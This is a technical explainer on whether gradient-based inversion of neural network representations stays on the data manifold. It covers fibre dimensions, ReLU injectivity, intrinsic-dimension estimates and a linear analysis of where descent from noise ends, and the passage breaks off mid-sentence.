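# Does gradient-based inversion of learned representations stay on the data manifold?

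## What does it mean to invert a representation, and what is the data manifold?

Representation inversion is a technique for studying trained neural networks. A network that classifies photographs works in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. The vector of activations that a chosen layer produces for an input x is the representation of x, written f(x). To invert a representation, a researcher fixes a target vector, usually the representation of a real photograph, and searches for an input that the network maps to that vector. The search uses gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the input, each reducing the difference between its representation and the target.

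An input's representation can match the target almost perfectly even when the input looks nothing like a photograph. Researchers often describe realism geometrically, asking whether the search stays on the data manifold, the thin, curved region of input space near which real data are assumed to lie.

### How the search works

The standard form of the problem comes from Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. Given a photograph x₀, they look for the image x that minimises

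‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the two representations. The second term is optional. In it, R is an image prior, a penalty that steers the search towards inputs with the properties of natural images, and λ sets its weight. Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised extreme pixel values and large differences between neighbouring pixels. They also divided the first term by ‖f(x₀)‖², which puts layers with large and small activations on the same scale.

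The procedure then has four steps, and the last three repeat:

1. Choose a start. Mahendran and Vedaldi used random noise, so that whatever appears in the result does not come from some other photograph.
2. Run the current input through the network as far as the chosen layer and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate, which means applying the chain rule layer by layer from the loss down to the pixels. If J is the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the representation with respect to the input), the gradient of the distance term is 2Jᵀ(f(x) − f(x₀)).
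4. Update the pixels and leave the network's weights alone. Mahendran and Vedaldi added momentum, so that each step mixes the new gradient with a decaying average of earlier ones. After a few hundred steps they cut the step size tenfold and carried on until the result settled.

The method needs only derivatives, so it is not limited to images. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) also applied it to speech recognition networks, starting from a noise waveform. They call the results model metamers, which are synthesised inputs whose activations at a layer match those of a natural input.

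The search can stall in one of the loss's many local minima, and an odd-looking image from a stalled search is not evidence about the layer. Feather and colleagues therefore accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same class as the original and its activations matched the target far better, on three separate measures, than those of randomly paired training examples match each other.

### Why researchers do it

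Inversion turns a vector of, say, 4,096 activations, which people can't read, into an image they can look at. A classifier should ignore lighting and viewpoint, so many different images should share one representation. Mahendran and Vedaldi reasoned that a sample of those images would show what a layer ignores. When they inverted deep layers for a photograph of a flamingo, they got several copies of the bird and its parts at different positions and scales, which suggests that these layers keep the parts and discard much of the layout. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) gives feature inversion a similar purpose, describing it as a way to analyse what information survives at each stage of a network.

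Gradient-based inversion is easy to confuse with two related techniques. The first, activation maximisation, also uses gradients to change the pixels, but it maximises the activation of a single neuron instead of matching a target vector. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes it alongside inversion. The second technique trains another network, a decoder, to output images from representations. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, recovered colours and rough contours this way, even from the predicted class probabilities. However, a decoder learns from real photographs, so some of what it outputs may come from its training data rather than the representation. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, preferred gradient-based inversion because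 it makes few assumptions about how a layer encodes information.

Gradient search has this problem too. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, argues that many inputs meet the same target, and that the starting point, the prior and the optimiser's path determine which one the search returns. This seems right, and it limits what we can learn from an inverted image. Repeating the search from several random starting points reveals which details depend on the starting point, but not which ones the prior supplied, because the prior is the same every time.

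### A circle in three dimensions

As a small example, suppose inputs have three coordinates (a, b, c) and all real data lie on the unit circle in the plane c = 0. The ambient dimension d, the number of coordinates of an input, is 3. The intrinsic dimension k, the number of independent directions of movement along the data, is 1, because a single angle fixes a point on a circle. The function f(a, b, c) = a serves as the network. It maps all of space to a line, so the representation dimension m is also 1. The point x₀ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) serves as the photograph, and its representation is 0.6.

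The *fibre*, or preimage, of a representation is the set of all inputs that the network maps to it. Here it is the plane a = 0.6, which crosses the circle at just two points, x₀ and (0.6, −0.8, 0). Every other point on the plane also matches the target exactly but is not real data.

The *null space* of the Jacobian contains the directions in which the representation does not change to first order. Here the Jacobian is the row (1, 0, 0), so its null space consists of all combinations of the b and c directions. In a real network the fibres curve, so the null space differs from one input to the next and describes the fibre only near that input.

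The *tangent* and *normal* directions depend only on the data, not on the network. At x₀ the tangent direction, along the circle, is (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The normal directions are perpendicular to it and include outward from the centre, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and straight up, (0, 0, 1). The null space and the normal directions overlap but are not the same. Steps straight up and outward both leave the circle, but only the outward step changes f.

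If the inversion starts from the random point (−1.2, 0.3, 2), the search moves only along a, because the gradient of the loss has no other component, and it stops at (0.6, 0.3, 2). This point matches the target representation perfectly but lies about 2.03 away from the circle, roughly twice the circle's radius. With an added prior that penalises c², the search ends at (0.6, 0.3, 0), about 0.33 away. The prior helps because the data are flat, but it contains no information about their roundness, so b stays at its starting value.

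### The manifold hypothesis

In the circle example the manifold is known, but nobody has an equation for the manifold of photographs, and even its existence is an assumption. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and the manifold hypothesis holds that real images occupy a region with far fewer independent directions. Meila and Zhang (2023), in *Manifold learning*, state it as the assumption that data come from a distribution supported on, or close to, a low-dimensional manifold, which is a set that looks like ordinary flat space near each point, as the surface of the Earth does.

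There are good reasons to find this plausible. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) traces low-dimensional structure to constraints from physical laws, with images of a solid object under changing light as one example. Meila and Zhang give the example of ethanol, whose nine atoms need 27 coordinates but whose shape changes mainly through the rotation of two groups of atoms. They show an estimated two-dimensional surface from 50,000 recorded configurations. In an example from *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021), images that depend on one parameter form a one-dimensional curve, however many pixels each image has.

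Tests of the manifold hypothesis exist, but Meila and Zhang judge them not practically useful at present, because they require the manifold's dimension, its volume and a measure of its curvature, which are usually unknown. Most work assumes the hypothesis without testing it. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) calls it "widely adopted", but wide adoption does not show that it holds for photographs.

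A single smooth sheet is probably too simple a model. Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, think that empirical data more likely lie near several manifolds than on one, and *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) adds that these manifolds may differ in dimension. A photograph of a blank wall can presumably vary in fewer ways than one of a crowded street. Estimates of k for image collections are far below d, but a single estimate for a whole collection averages over such differences.

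### Why "near" is the useful question

A circle has no volume in three-dimensional space, just as a line has no area on a page. The same holds for any smooth surface with k smaller than d. In the example above, the search would have landed on the circle only if the random start had b equal to exactly 0.8 or −0.8 and c equal to exactly 0, which has zero probability. An optimised image therefore almost never lies exactly on the data manifold unless something forces it there. Testing for exact membership would not distinguish a faintly grainy photograph from pure static, and even ordinary photographs would fail because they contain sensor noise.

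The likelihood of an image under the distribution of natural images can't directly tell us whether it lies on the manifold, because a distribution confined to a set of zero volume has no density in the surrounding space. *Rao-Blackwellized Score Matching on Manifolds* (2026) notes that the gradient of the log density is also undefined in this case, and that methods for estimating it work only after one adds some noise. Choosing how much noise to add then amounts to choosing how thick the manifold is.

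How close an inverted image comes to the data manifold depends on how distance is measured. Researchers use five kinds of test.

**Human recognition** can be used to judge naturalness without a formula. Feather and colleagues asked people to match images to one of 16 object categories and speech to one of 793 words. The scores need careful interpretation, because guessing among 16 options is right about 6% of the time, and Feather and colleagues warn that people can beat chance even on severely distorted images. People can also recognize an object's class when the image is unrealistic, as with a child's drawing of a dog.

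Researchers can also test metamers made from one network by having other networks classify them. This takes few resources, and in the experiments of Feather and colleagues the networks' scores correlated closely with those of humans. But networks can share a weakness. The speech networks in the study all began with the same simulated cochlea, which Feather and colleagues suggest may have helped metamers transfer between them. Classifiers also tend to lack a "none of these" option. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015), Mahendran and Vedaldi's follow-up to their first paper, describes images that a network confidently assigns to a class even though they look like no member of it.

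**Natural-image statistics.** Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so one can check whether those in an inverted image do too. Failing this check is evidence that the image is off the manifold, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is on the manifold, because neighbouring pixels in a uniform grey square also have similar values. The check is also circular if the prior used in the search already penalised differences between neighbouring pixels.

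One way to check an inverted image is to measure its distance to the nearest photograph in a large collection, but straight-line distance can mislead. In Meila and Zhang's ethanol example, most points on the line between two possible configurations of the molecule are physically impossible. Similarly, averaging two photographs pixel by pixel produces a double exposure that is closer to each photograph than they are to each other. A genuine new photograph can also be far from everything in the collection. Perceptual distances handle small shifts better, but those that compare a trained network's activations instead of raw pixels bring in that network's blind spots.

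**Distance to a generative model's range.** A generator is a network that turns a short vector into an image, and its range is the set of all images it can produce. The range is a continuous surface rather than a set of scattered examples, and *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) computes its tangent directions from the generator's Jacobian. But the range is only an approximation of the data manifold. In that paper, the generator is trained on public images and the network under study on private ones. A real photograph counts as unrealistic if the generator cannot produce it, while any flawed image the generator does produce has a distance of zero. Finding the nearest point in the range usually takes another gradient search, and if that search stalls, the measured distance is too large.

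### Realistic is not the same as recovered

All five tests check whether an inverted image resembles real data, which discussions of inversion often confuse with whether it resembles the particular photograph that supplied the target. In the circle example, a search that ended at (0.6, −0.8, 0) would have produced a realistic input that wasn't the original. If the search had ended at (0.6, 0.8, 0.05), it would have nearly recovered the original but left the manifold, like a grainy copy of a photograph.

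At early layers the two tend to coincide, because few images share a representation there and the search has few ways to go wrong. Onoo and colleagues measured recovery by the correlation between original and reconstructed pixels. For VGG19, a standard image classifier, they recovered photographs closely from lower and middle layers even after adding heavy noise to the target. At late layers the two can differ. For some networks, Feather and colleagues report late-layer metamers that people can recognise even though they look plainly different from the original. They note that a recognition test alone is not enough to distinguish these metamers from faithful copies.

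A good match in the representation guarantees neither property. Shu shows three searches that start from different noise and reach similar matches, yet align only weakly with the source image. However, this comparison comes from a single-author preprint, which uses it to motivate a rival method. Favouring realistic images can even hide a failure to recover the source. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) notes that any natural-looking image that roughly fits a blurry prediction will satisfy one training loss, so crisp detail may be invented.

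Which property matters depends on the purpose of the inversion. Peng and colleagues study attacks that try to reconstruct private training data, such as faces, from a trained model. A convincing face that resembles nobody in the data is of little use to an attacker. For someone who wants to know what a layer discards, a realistic image that differs from the original is close to ideal, because every difference shows something the layer discards.

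## How many inputs share the same representation?

A representation usually has far fewer coordinates than the image that produced it, so many inputs must share it. Linear algebra gives the size of this set of inputs, called the fibre. It is harder to say how much of the fibre lies on the data manifold, because that depends on properties of photographs and trained networks that researchers know only roughly.

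### The dimension of a fibre

Suppose an input x has d coordinates and its representation f(x) has m. A small step v changes the representation by approximately Jv, where the Jacobian J has m rows and d columns. The rank of J is the number of independent directions in which the representation can move. The null space, where Jv = 0, has the remaining dimensions:

dimension of the null space = d − rank(J)

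If J has the same rank at every point near x, the constant rank theorem extends this from small steps to the fibre itself. The fibre near x is then a smooth surface with d − rank(J) dimensions.

*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (Benfenati and Marta, 2021) gives a linear example. The function maps three numbers to two, using a matrix with rows (1, 2, 2) and (3, 1, 5). The matrix has rank 2, so moving the input along one direction, (8, 1, −5), leaves the output unchanged. The inputs (1, 1, 1) and (9, 2, −4) both give the output (5, 9), as does every other point on the line through them.

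For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, d is 150,528. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 features just before its final layer. The rank can't exceed 2,048, so each fibre has at least 150,528 − 2,048 = 148,480 dimensions. One common version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, represents an image by 512 numbers. This leaves at least 150,016 dimensions, or 99.7% of the independent directions in which the image can change.

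These figures are minimums because the rank can be lower than m. Benfenati and Marta point out that it can't exceed the width of the narrowest layer along the way. It also falls by one if the outputs are class probabilities, because they must add up to 1. For MNIST, which contains 784-pixel images of handwritten digits in ten classes, that leaves 784 − 9 = 775 dimensions. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (Benfenati and Marta, 2024) gives 774, treating the ten outputs as independent.

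### ReLU networks and injective layers

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that such a network divides its input space into convex polytopes, regions with flat sides. Within each polytope the same units are active, so the network is linear. A fibre is therefore flat inside each polytope, and the null space describes it exactly. At a border some unit switches on or off, so the fibre can bend and gain or lose dimensions.

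The set of inputs that share an output can have a different dimension for each output. Benfenati and Marta give the example of ReLU(3a) on points (a, b, c), where the output is 3 on the two-dimensional plane a = 1 and 0 on the three-dimensional half of the space where a ≤ 0.

A function is *injective* if no two inputs share an output, so every fibre is a single point. Behrmann and colleagues work out when an input x to a ReLU layer, y = ReLU(Ax + b), is the only one that gives its output. An active unit gives a linear equation for x, because its output equals one row of Ax + b. An inactive unit gives only an inequality, because its row could be zero or any negative number. If x has n dimensions and n of the active units' rows of A are linearly independent, the equations determine x completely. With fewer, the inequalities could still narrow x down to a point, but only if enough of their boundaries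 met exactly there, which Behrmann and colleagues consider very unlikely unless someone designs the layer that way. Normally the inequalities leave either a bounded polytope or a region that extends to infinity.

Behrmann and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network whose first layer had 3,500 ReLU units, chosen so that roughly 784 would be active at once. They treated the fibre as a single point whenever 784 or more units were active. When between 723 and 784 units were active, some test digits had bounded fibres and others had unbounded ones. The bounded fibres were so tight that changes within them were imperceptible. But with a first layer of only 100 units, they could alter an image of a 3 until it looked like a 6 or a 4 without changing any of the 100 activations.

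*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) proves that a ReLU layer with n inputs needs at least 2n units to be injective on every possible input. Suppose there are no offsets b. For any input x, the weight rows of the active units must include n independent rows, or some change to x would have no effect on the output. For the input −x, all the signs flip, so none of these units is active, and the units that are active must also include n independent rows. With a single input number, for instance, ReLU(x) maps every negative value to zero, and adding a second unit, ReLU(−x), preserves those values.

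Having 2n units isn't enough, because the rows of the weight matrix must also point in suitable directions. For large layers with random Gaussian weights, Puthawala and colleagues show that the required width is between 3.4n and 10.5n. The MNIST experiment's 3,500 units are about 4.5 times the number of pixels, which is within this uncertain range, although trained weights are not random.

These results help explain why early layers are easier to invert. The first layer of VGG19 produces 64 values at each pixel position, which turns 150,528 input values into about 3.2 million, so its width doesn't prevent it from being injective. A layer with 2,048 features can't be injective on all images, whatever its weights.

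### Small singular values make the fibre larger in practice

A gradient search almost always matches its target with some small error, so the set that matters in practice is the *approximate fibre*, which contains all inputs whose representations lie within a tolerance ε of the target.

The singular values of J determine how large this set is. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular input directions vᵢ with singular values σᵢ, where a step of length t along vᵢ changes the representation by tσᵢ. A step of up to ε/σᵢ along vᵢ therefore stays within the search's tolerance, as long as J stays roughly constant along the way. With ε = 0.01, the largest allowed step is 0.001 when σ = 10 and 10 when σ = 0.001. For this search, the second direction is effectively in the null space, even though its singular value isn't exactly zero. The effective dimension of the fibre is then d minus the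 number of singular values large enough to matter, and that number can be well below m.

Behrmann and colleagues computed the singular values of small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs. In one network, the largest singular value grew from layer to layer while the small ones shrank considerably. At the sixth layer, which reduces the resolution, many singular values disappeared. The remaining directions became easier to invert, but the set of inputs sharing exactly the same representation gained dimensions. Behrmann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and information loss.

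A network can be injective and still be very hard to invert. Leaky ReLU units, for example, multiply negative numbers by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero, so in principle they lose no information. But if the factor is 0.01, they shrink a change in a negative input to one hundredth of its size, and a search with a modest tolerance can miss it.

### How much of the fibre is realistic?

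A fibre with 148,480 dimensions does not necessarily contain many realistic images. Puthawala and colleagues note that a layer which merges some inputs can still be injective on a subset of them. For example, a layer that applies ReLU directly to its inputs maps all negative numbers to zero but leaves positive numbers unchanged. For inversion, the subset of interest is the data manifold.

We can estimate how often the manifold overlaps itself by counting equations. Specifying a point on a k-dimensional manifold takes k numbers, so specifying a pair of points x and y takes 2k. Requiring f(x) = f(y) imposes m equations. If m is greater than 2k, there are more equations than unknowns, and normally no pair of different points satisfies them all. This is the idea behind Whitney's embedding theorem, which says that a *generic* smooth map from a compact smooth k-dimensional manifold into more than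 2k dimensions is injective. "Generic" here means that if a map does send two different points to the same place, an arbitrarily small adjustment to the map can separate them.

The circle from the earlier example has k = 1. Mapping the circle to a line makes it overlap itself, which is why the fibre of 0.6 contained two points. Mapping it to a plane can produce a figure of eight, and a small nudge to that curve moves the crossing but doesn't remove it. In three dimensions, a small nudge separates the two strands.

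If this count applies to a real network, the enormous fibre of a photograph meets the data manifold only at the photograph itself. Their dimensions add up to less than d, so the two would normally not meet at all, and they do here only because the target came from a real image.

Whether m exceeds 2k depends on the intrinsic dimension of photographs. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. On a k-dimensional surface, the number of data points within a distance r grows roughly as rᵏ, so k can be estimated from the spacing of the neighbours. Their estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, depending on how many neighbours they used. Even at the highest estimate, 87 features are enough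 for m to exceed 2k.

Later estimates from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, are higher. Stanczuk, Batzolis and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, make many slightly noisy copies of an image and record the direction in which the model moves each one. These corrections point back towards the manifold, so they span its normal directions. Subtracting the number of normal directions from d gives k. For MNIST, this gives values of k on the order of 100, several times the nearest-neighbour estimate.

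Both methods are imprecise. Nearest-neighbour estimates tend to be too low when k is large, because the number of images needed to fill a k-dimensional region grows exponentially with k. Diffusion estimates depend on how well the model has learned the data and on the amount of noise added. The table shows how high k could be before the count no longer guarantees a single point.

| Representation of a 224 × 224 image | m | Minimum fibre dimension | Largest k with m > 2k |
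|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 features | 2,048 | 148,480 | 1,023 |
| ImageNet class scores | 1,000 | 149,528 | 499 |
| CLIP embedding | 512 | 150,016 | 255 |

The nearest-neighbour estimates are well below all three limits. If the diffusion estimate for ImageNet exceeded the nearest-neighbour estimate by the same factor as for MNIST, k would be above 300. This crude extrapolation would make k too high for CLIP's 512 numbers but still low enough for the other two.

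### Why a trained network need not be generic

The count applies to typical smooth functions, and there are several reasons to doubt that a trained classifier is one. ReLU units are not smooth, and they can map whole regions to the same value. For example, ReLU(a) maps the half of the circle where a ≤ 0 to 0. Adjusting the weights slightly changes how much of the circle maps to 0 but doesn't stop this from happening.

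Puthawala and colleagues prove a result for ReLU networks that resembles Whitney's. If a network maps an n-dimensional space into 2n + 1 dimensions, an injective ReLU network can approximate it. But the trained network itself may still map different images to the same representation.

Architecture also affects how many inputs share a representation. ResNets average each feature over all positions in the image before classifying it, so moving an object slightly to the left changes the representation very little. The shifted image is as realistic as the original, so the shift moves along the data manifold.

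Training also encourages different inputs to share a representation, since a classifier should give the same answer for all photographs of dogs. Its loss rewards the network for separating dogs from cats, but not for separating one dog from another. Even if the network gives every photograph a different representation, some of these representations can end up closer together than the tolerance of a search.

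### Measurements on trained networks

Benfenati and Marta's 2021 paper gives an algorithm for exploring a fibre. At the current input, it computes JᵀJ, whose eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero span the null space. It takes a short step along one of these eigenvectors, then repeats the calculation at the new point. A companion algorithm moves from one fibre to another by stepping along eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. The theory comes from *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (Benfenati and Marta, 2022), which defines the length of a path through input space by how far the output moves as the input follows the path. A path that stays on a fibre therefore has length zero.

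The first version handled only one-dimensional fibres. For larger ones, the 2024 paper considers a grid, but on MNIST, where the fibres have 774 dimensions, ten rounds would produce more than 10²³²⁹ points. The paper therefore uses a random walk that chooses a new combination of null directions at each step. The walk stays on the fibre only approximately, because straight steps drift away from a curved surface. It can also produce impossible pixel values, and moving these back into the permitted range may take the image off the fibre. The walk can reach only the connected piece of the fibre on which it starts.

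Nothing in this procedure favours realistic images. On average, only k/d of a random direction's squared length lies along the manifold, or about 0.03% for photographs with k = 43. Unless the null space aligns with the manifold, almost all of each step leads away from realistic images.

The local dimension also doesn't show how far a fibre extends, since a line a millimetre long has the same dimension as an infinite one. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, measured something closer to overall extent. They used random slices to measure the size of the region of inputs to which a classifier assigns a given class with a probability above some threshold.

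The method works because two flat subspaces normally intersect only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the surrounding space. In three dimensions, for example, a line usually meets a plane but misses another line. Fort and colleagues drew a random subspace of dimension s through a training image from outside the target class, then used gradient descent within that subspace to raise the target class's probability. They repeated this for many values of s to find s*, the value at which the search typically reached a probability of 50%. The effective dimension of the region is then D − s*, where D is the number of input coordinates.

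A confidence region isn't a flat subspace, so they needed a more general notion of dimension. They project the region onto a unit sphere around the starting image and compute its Gaussian width,

w(S) = E[max g·x, over all x in S]

where g is a random Gaussian vector and E denotes the average over many such vectors. The squared width w² takes the place of the dimension, and a result called Gordon's escape-through-a-mesh theorem shows that a random slice is likely to miss the region when w² is well below D − s.

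For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where D = 3,072, all ten classes had effective dimensions above 3,000. Random slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were therefore enough to reach any class. Fort and colleagues also report that more accurate and more robust models have higher-dimensional regions, so a large region doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is bad.

The effective dimension describes how wide the confidence region is as seen from the starting image, which is different from a fibre dimension. A fibre requires every output to have a particular value, which imposes one equation per independent output. A confidence region requires only that one probability exceed a threshold, so it contains parts of many fibres. It has the full 3,072 dimensions in the ordinary sense, because small changes in any direction leave the probability above the threshold.

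The same dimension count suggests that most of the inputs the slices find are unrealistic. If CIFAR-10 photographs lie on a 26-dimensional manifold, a random 72-dimensional slice should miss it almost entirely, since 26 + 72 is far below 3,072. The slice does touch the manifold at the training image it passes through, but that image belongs to another class. The regions where the classifier confidently predicts a class therefore extend far beyond the photographs of that class.

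Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, examined a much larger model, ImageBind, which represents several kinds of data in a shared space. Its image network turns a 224 × 224 photograph into 1,024 numbers. The Jacobian therefore has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, and its null space has at least 149,504 dimensions. A few of its singular values were much larger than the rest. They also tested 10,000 random directions in the null space and found that the representation barely changed along them. It changed about 10,000 times as fast along the directions that their gradient search followed.

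They then started from one photograph and adjusted its pixels, by amounts too small to see, until its representation nearly matched that of another photograph. The resulting images looked like a church, some golf carts and a strawberry, but all had nearly the same representation as a photograph of a boy holding a fish. They report similar results for every image they tried and for several other vision transformers.

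Salman and colleagues describe the fibres as piecewise linear, which assumes ReLU units. Vision transformers typically use smooth activation functions, and their attention layers are also smooth, so their fibres bend gradually. The matching experiment, which doesn't depend on this assumption, shows that the approximate fibre of one photograph passes extremely close to unrelated photographs, even if it never contains them exactly.

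### Different images with the same class scores

The clearest evidence on realistic images comes from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018). *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* describes a classifier that is invertible by design. It turns an image with d coordinates into a vector z that also has d coordinates, and every z corresponds to exactly one image. For ImageNet, 1,000 coordinates of z serve as the logits, the scores from which the network computes its class probabilities. The other coordinates have no effect on those probabilities.

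This makes it possible to construct points on a fibre without a search. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits from image A with the remaining coordinates from image B and ran the network backwards on the combined vector. The resulting image has exactly the same 1,000 logits as A but looks like B. By repeating this with different choices of B, they produced a series of images with unrelated content and identical class probabilities.

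The images look close to natural, although some contain coloured artefacts. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to VGG19's 28.7%. To check that the result wasn't peculiar to invertible networks, Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient descent to match the logits of a standard ResNet, starting from other images. They found the same failure, although the logits matched only approximately.

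They call this *excessive invariance*, because the logits don't change when the content of the image does. They attribute it largely to the standard training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for using enough information to predict the label but not for using all the relevant information. In a toy example, the data lie on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10, and a classifier has to tell them apart. A classifier that measures the length of only the first 99 coordinates can reach perfect accuracy on ordinary samples. But changing only the last coordinate can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer.

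To measure how much class information the logits leave out on MNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on only the coordinates that the logits ignore. Its test error was 0.34%, slightly lower than the logits' 0.39%. They then changed the training loss to penalise class information in the ignored coordinates. The second classifier's error rose to 27.7%, while the logits' error was 0.38%. After that, moving along a fibre changed the style of a digit but no longer turned it into a different digit. So this invariance is partly a product of training, and a fibre's size doesn't determine what it contains.

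These results seem to contradict the one-point count. With 1,000 logits and k of at most 43, a generic map should give every photograph its own logits. (The count doesn't apply to MNIST, where ten logits are too few even with the lowest estimate of k.) The network may not be generic and may merge different photographs, or k may be much higher than the nearest-neighbour estimates. The constructed images may also lie slightly off the manifold, in which case the collisions wouldn't contradict the count. Jacobsen and colleagues judged realism by eye, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

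The last explanation needs the fewest assumptions. Giving image B the logits of image A means satisfying 1,000 equations by adjusting 150,528 pixel values, which leaves room for many solutions. If the network is sensitive to some of the directions in which the pixels can move, the required change can be very small, as Salman and colleagues found for ImageBind. The fibre might then meet the exact manifold only once and still contain images that differ invisibly from a great many other photographs.

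The one-point count is therefore a poor guide to whether an inversion can end at a realistic image other than the original. It assumes exact matches on an exact manifold, but a search allows small errors in the representation and viewers accept small errors in the pixels. With those tolerances, a late-layer fibre can come close to many realistic images, though only a tiny part of the fibre is near any of them. The part a search reaches depends on where it starts and how it moves.

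## Where does gradient descent from a random start end up?

At late layers, a search from random noise usually ends at an image that matches the target but still looks like noise. The reason is easiest to see in a network with a single linear layer, where we can calculate the end point exactly. Real networks differ from this one, but experiments on images and sounds broadly agree with the calculation.

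### The linear case

Suppose f(x) = Ax, where A is a matrix with m rows and d columns. Let p be a photograph, y = Ap its representation, and s the random start. For the loss ‖Ax − y‖², a gradient step of size η moves the current image x to

x − 2ηAᵀ(Ax − y)

Multiplying a vector by Aᵀ gives a weighted sum of the rows of A, so every step stays within the *row space*, the set of all such sums. The row space is perpendicular to the null space. Any image therefore splits into a row-space part and a null-space part, and the search can change only the row-space part. If η is small enough, the row-space part converges to A⁺y, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, the matrix that turns a representation into the smallest input that produces it. The search ends at

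x_end = A⁺y + (I − A⁺A)s

Here I is the identity matrix, and multiplying the start by I − A⁺A leaves only its null-space part. Because y came from the photograph, A⁺y is the photograph's row-space part. The final image is therefore the row-space part of the photograph plus the null-space part of the start.

For example, a network might output the average of a two-pixel image. If the original photograph is (0.9, 0.1), the target output is 0.5. Gradient descent from (0.2, 0.4) starts with an average of 0.3. The gradient is the same for both pixels, so descent raises both by 0.2 and stops at (0.4, 0.6). This image has the correct average, but its second pixel is brighter than its first, unlike in the photograph, because descent didn't change the difference between the starting pixels.

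The end point is also the closest point to the start on the fibre. Any other image with the same representation has the same row-space part and differs only in its null-space part, which puts it further from the start. This explains why a search that starts from a realistic image tends to end at a realistic image of the wrong thing, as in the experiments of Salman and colleagues, which started from a photograph and ended at something that looked like that photograph. For the same reason, a search that starts from noise tends to end at noise.

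In practice, some noise remains in the row space too. Along an input direction with singular value σ, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 2ησ², where η is the step size. Suppose η is 1/(2σ_max²), where σ_max is the largest singular value, so that one step removes the error in that direction. After 24,000 steps, 9% of the error remains in a direction with a singular value 100 times smaller, and 98% remains if the singular value is 1,000 times smaller.

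### How much of the noise survives

White noise has the same variance in every direction, so the share that survives is the share of directions in the null space. For a 224 × 224 colour image and 2,048 independent features, this is

(150,528 − 2,048) / 150,528 ≈ 98.6%

If the starting image's pixels have a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0497, a difference no viewer could see.

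How much of the photograph appears in the final image depends on the rows of A. If they point in random directions, the photograph appears at an average of 1.4% of its original contrast. For a photograph whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, this contrast is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The final image matches all 2,048 features perfectly but is only about 0.7% closer to the photograph than the starting image was.

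Now suppose each feature is the average of one colour over a block of 8 × 8 pixels. With 28 × 28 blocks and three colours, there are 2,352 features. The null space is almost as large as before, and 98.4% of the noise variance survives. But the search recovers a blocky 28 × 28 thumbnail of the photograph under a light grain, in which many objects would be recognisable. Photographs vary mostly over large areas, so block averages capture much more of a photograph than the same number of random measurements. The two networks' inversions therefore look completely different, even though their fibres have nearly equal dimension.

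### Starting from a blank image

One remedy is to start without noise (s = 0). The start then has no null-space part, so the search ends at A⁺y, the smallest-norm image that matches the target. In the two-pixel example, this is (0.5, 0.5).

A blank start avoids the noise, but the result still lacks the difference between the two pixels, which was 0.8 in the photograph. That difference lies in the null space and has no effect on y, so matching the target cannot restore it.

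Even a search from a blank start can end at a noisy image. If the rows of A are random, a search from uniform grey ends at a faint copy of the photograph mixed with a random-looking pattern about 8.5 times as strong. The pattern comes from the rows of A, because the search can build its image only from them. If A takes block averages instead, the same search gives a clean thumbnail. So noise in an inverted image may be left over from the start or added by the network's gradients, and a blank start removes only the first kind.

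### What changes in a real network

In a real network, the Jacobian J takes the place of A and changes as the image changes. Each step lies in the row space of the current Jacobian, and that space shifts slightly from one step to the next. A direction in the null space at the start may not stay there, so gradient descent can remove noise that would have remained in a linear network.

With plain gradient descent, each step adds one direction, so 24,000 steps can change the image in at most 24,000 of its 150,528 dimensions. This does not strictly limit how much noise the search can remove, because a single step from the start to uniform grey would remove all of it. But the gradient is unlikely to point that way unless the noise affects the features, and at late layers much of it may not. Peng and colleagues have measured how closely gradients follow the data manifold in attacks that use a generative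 model.

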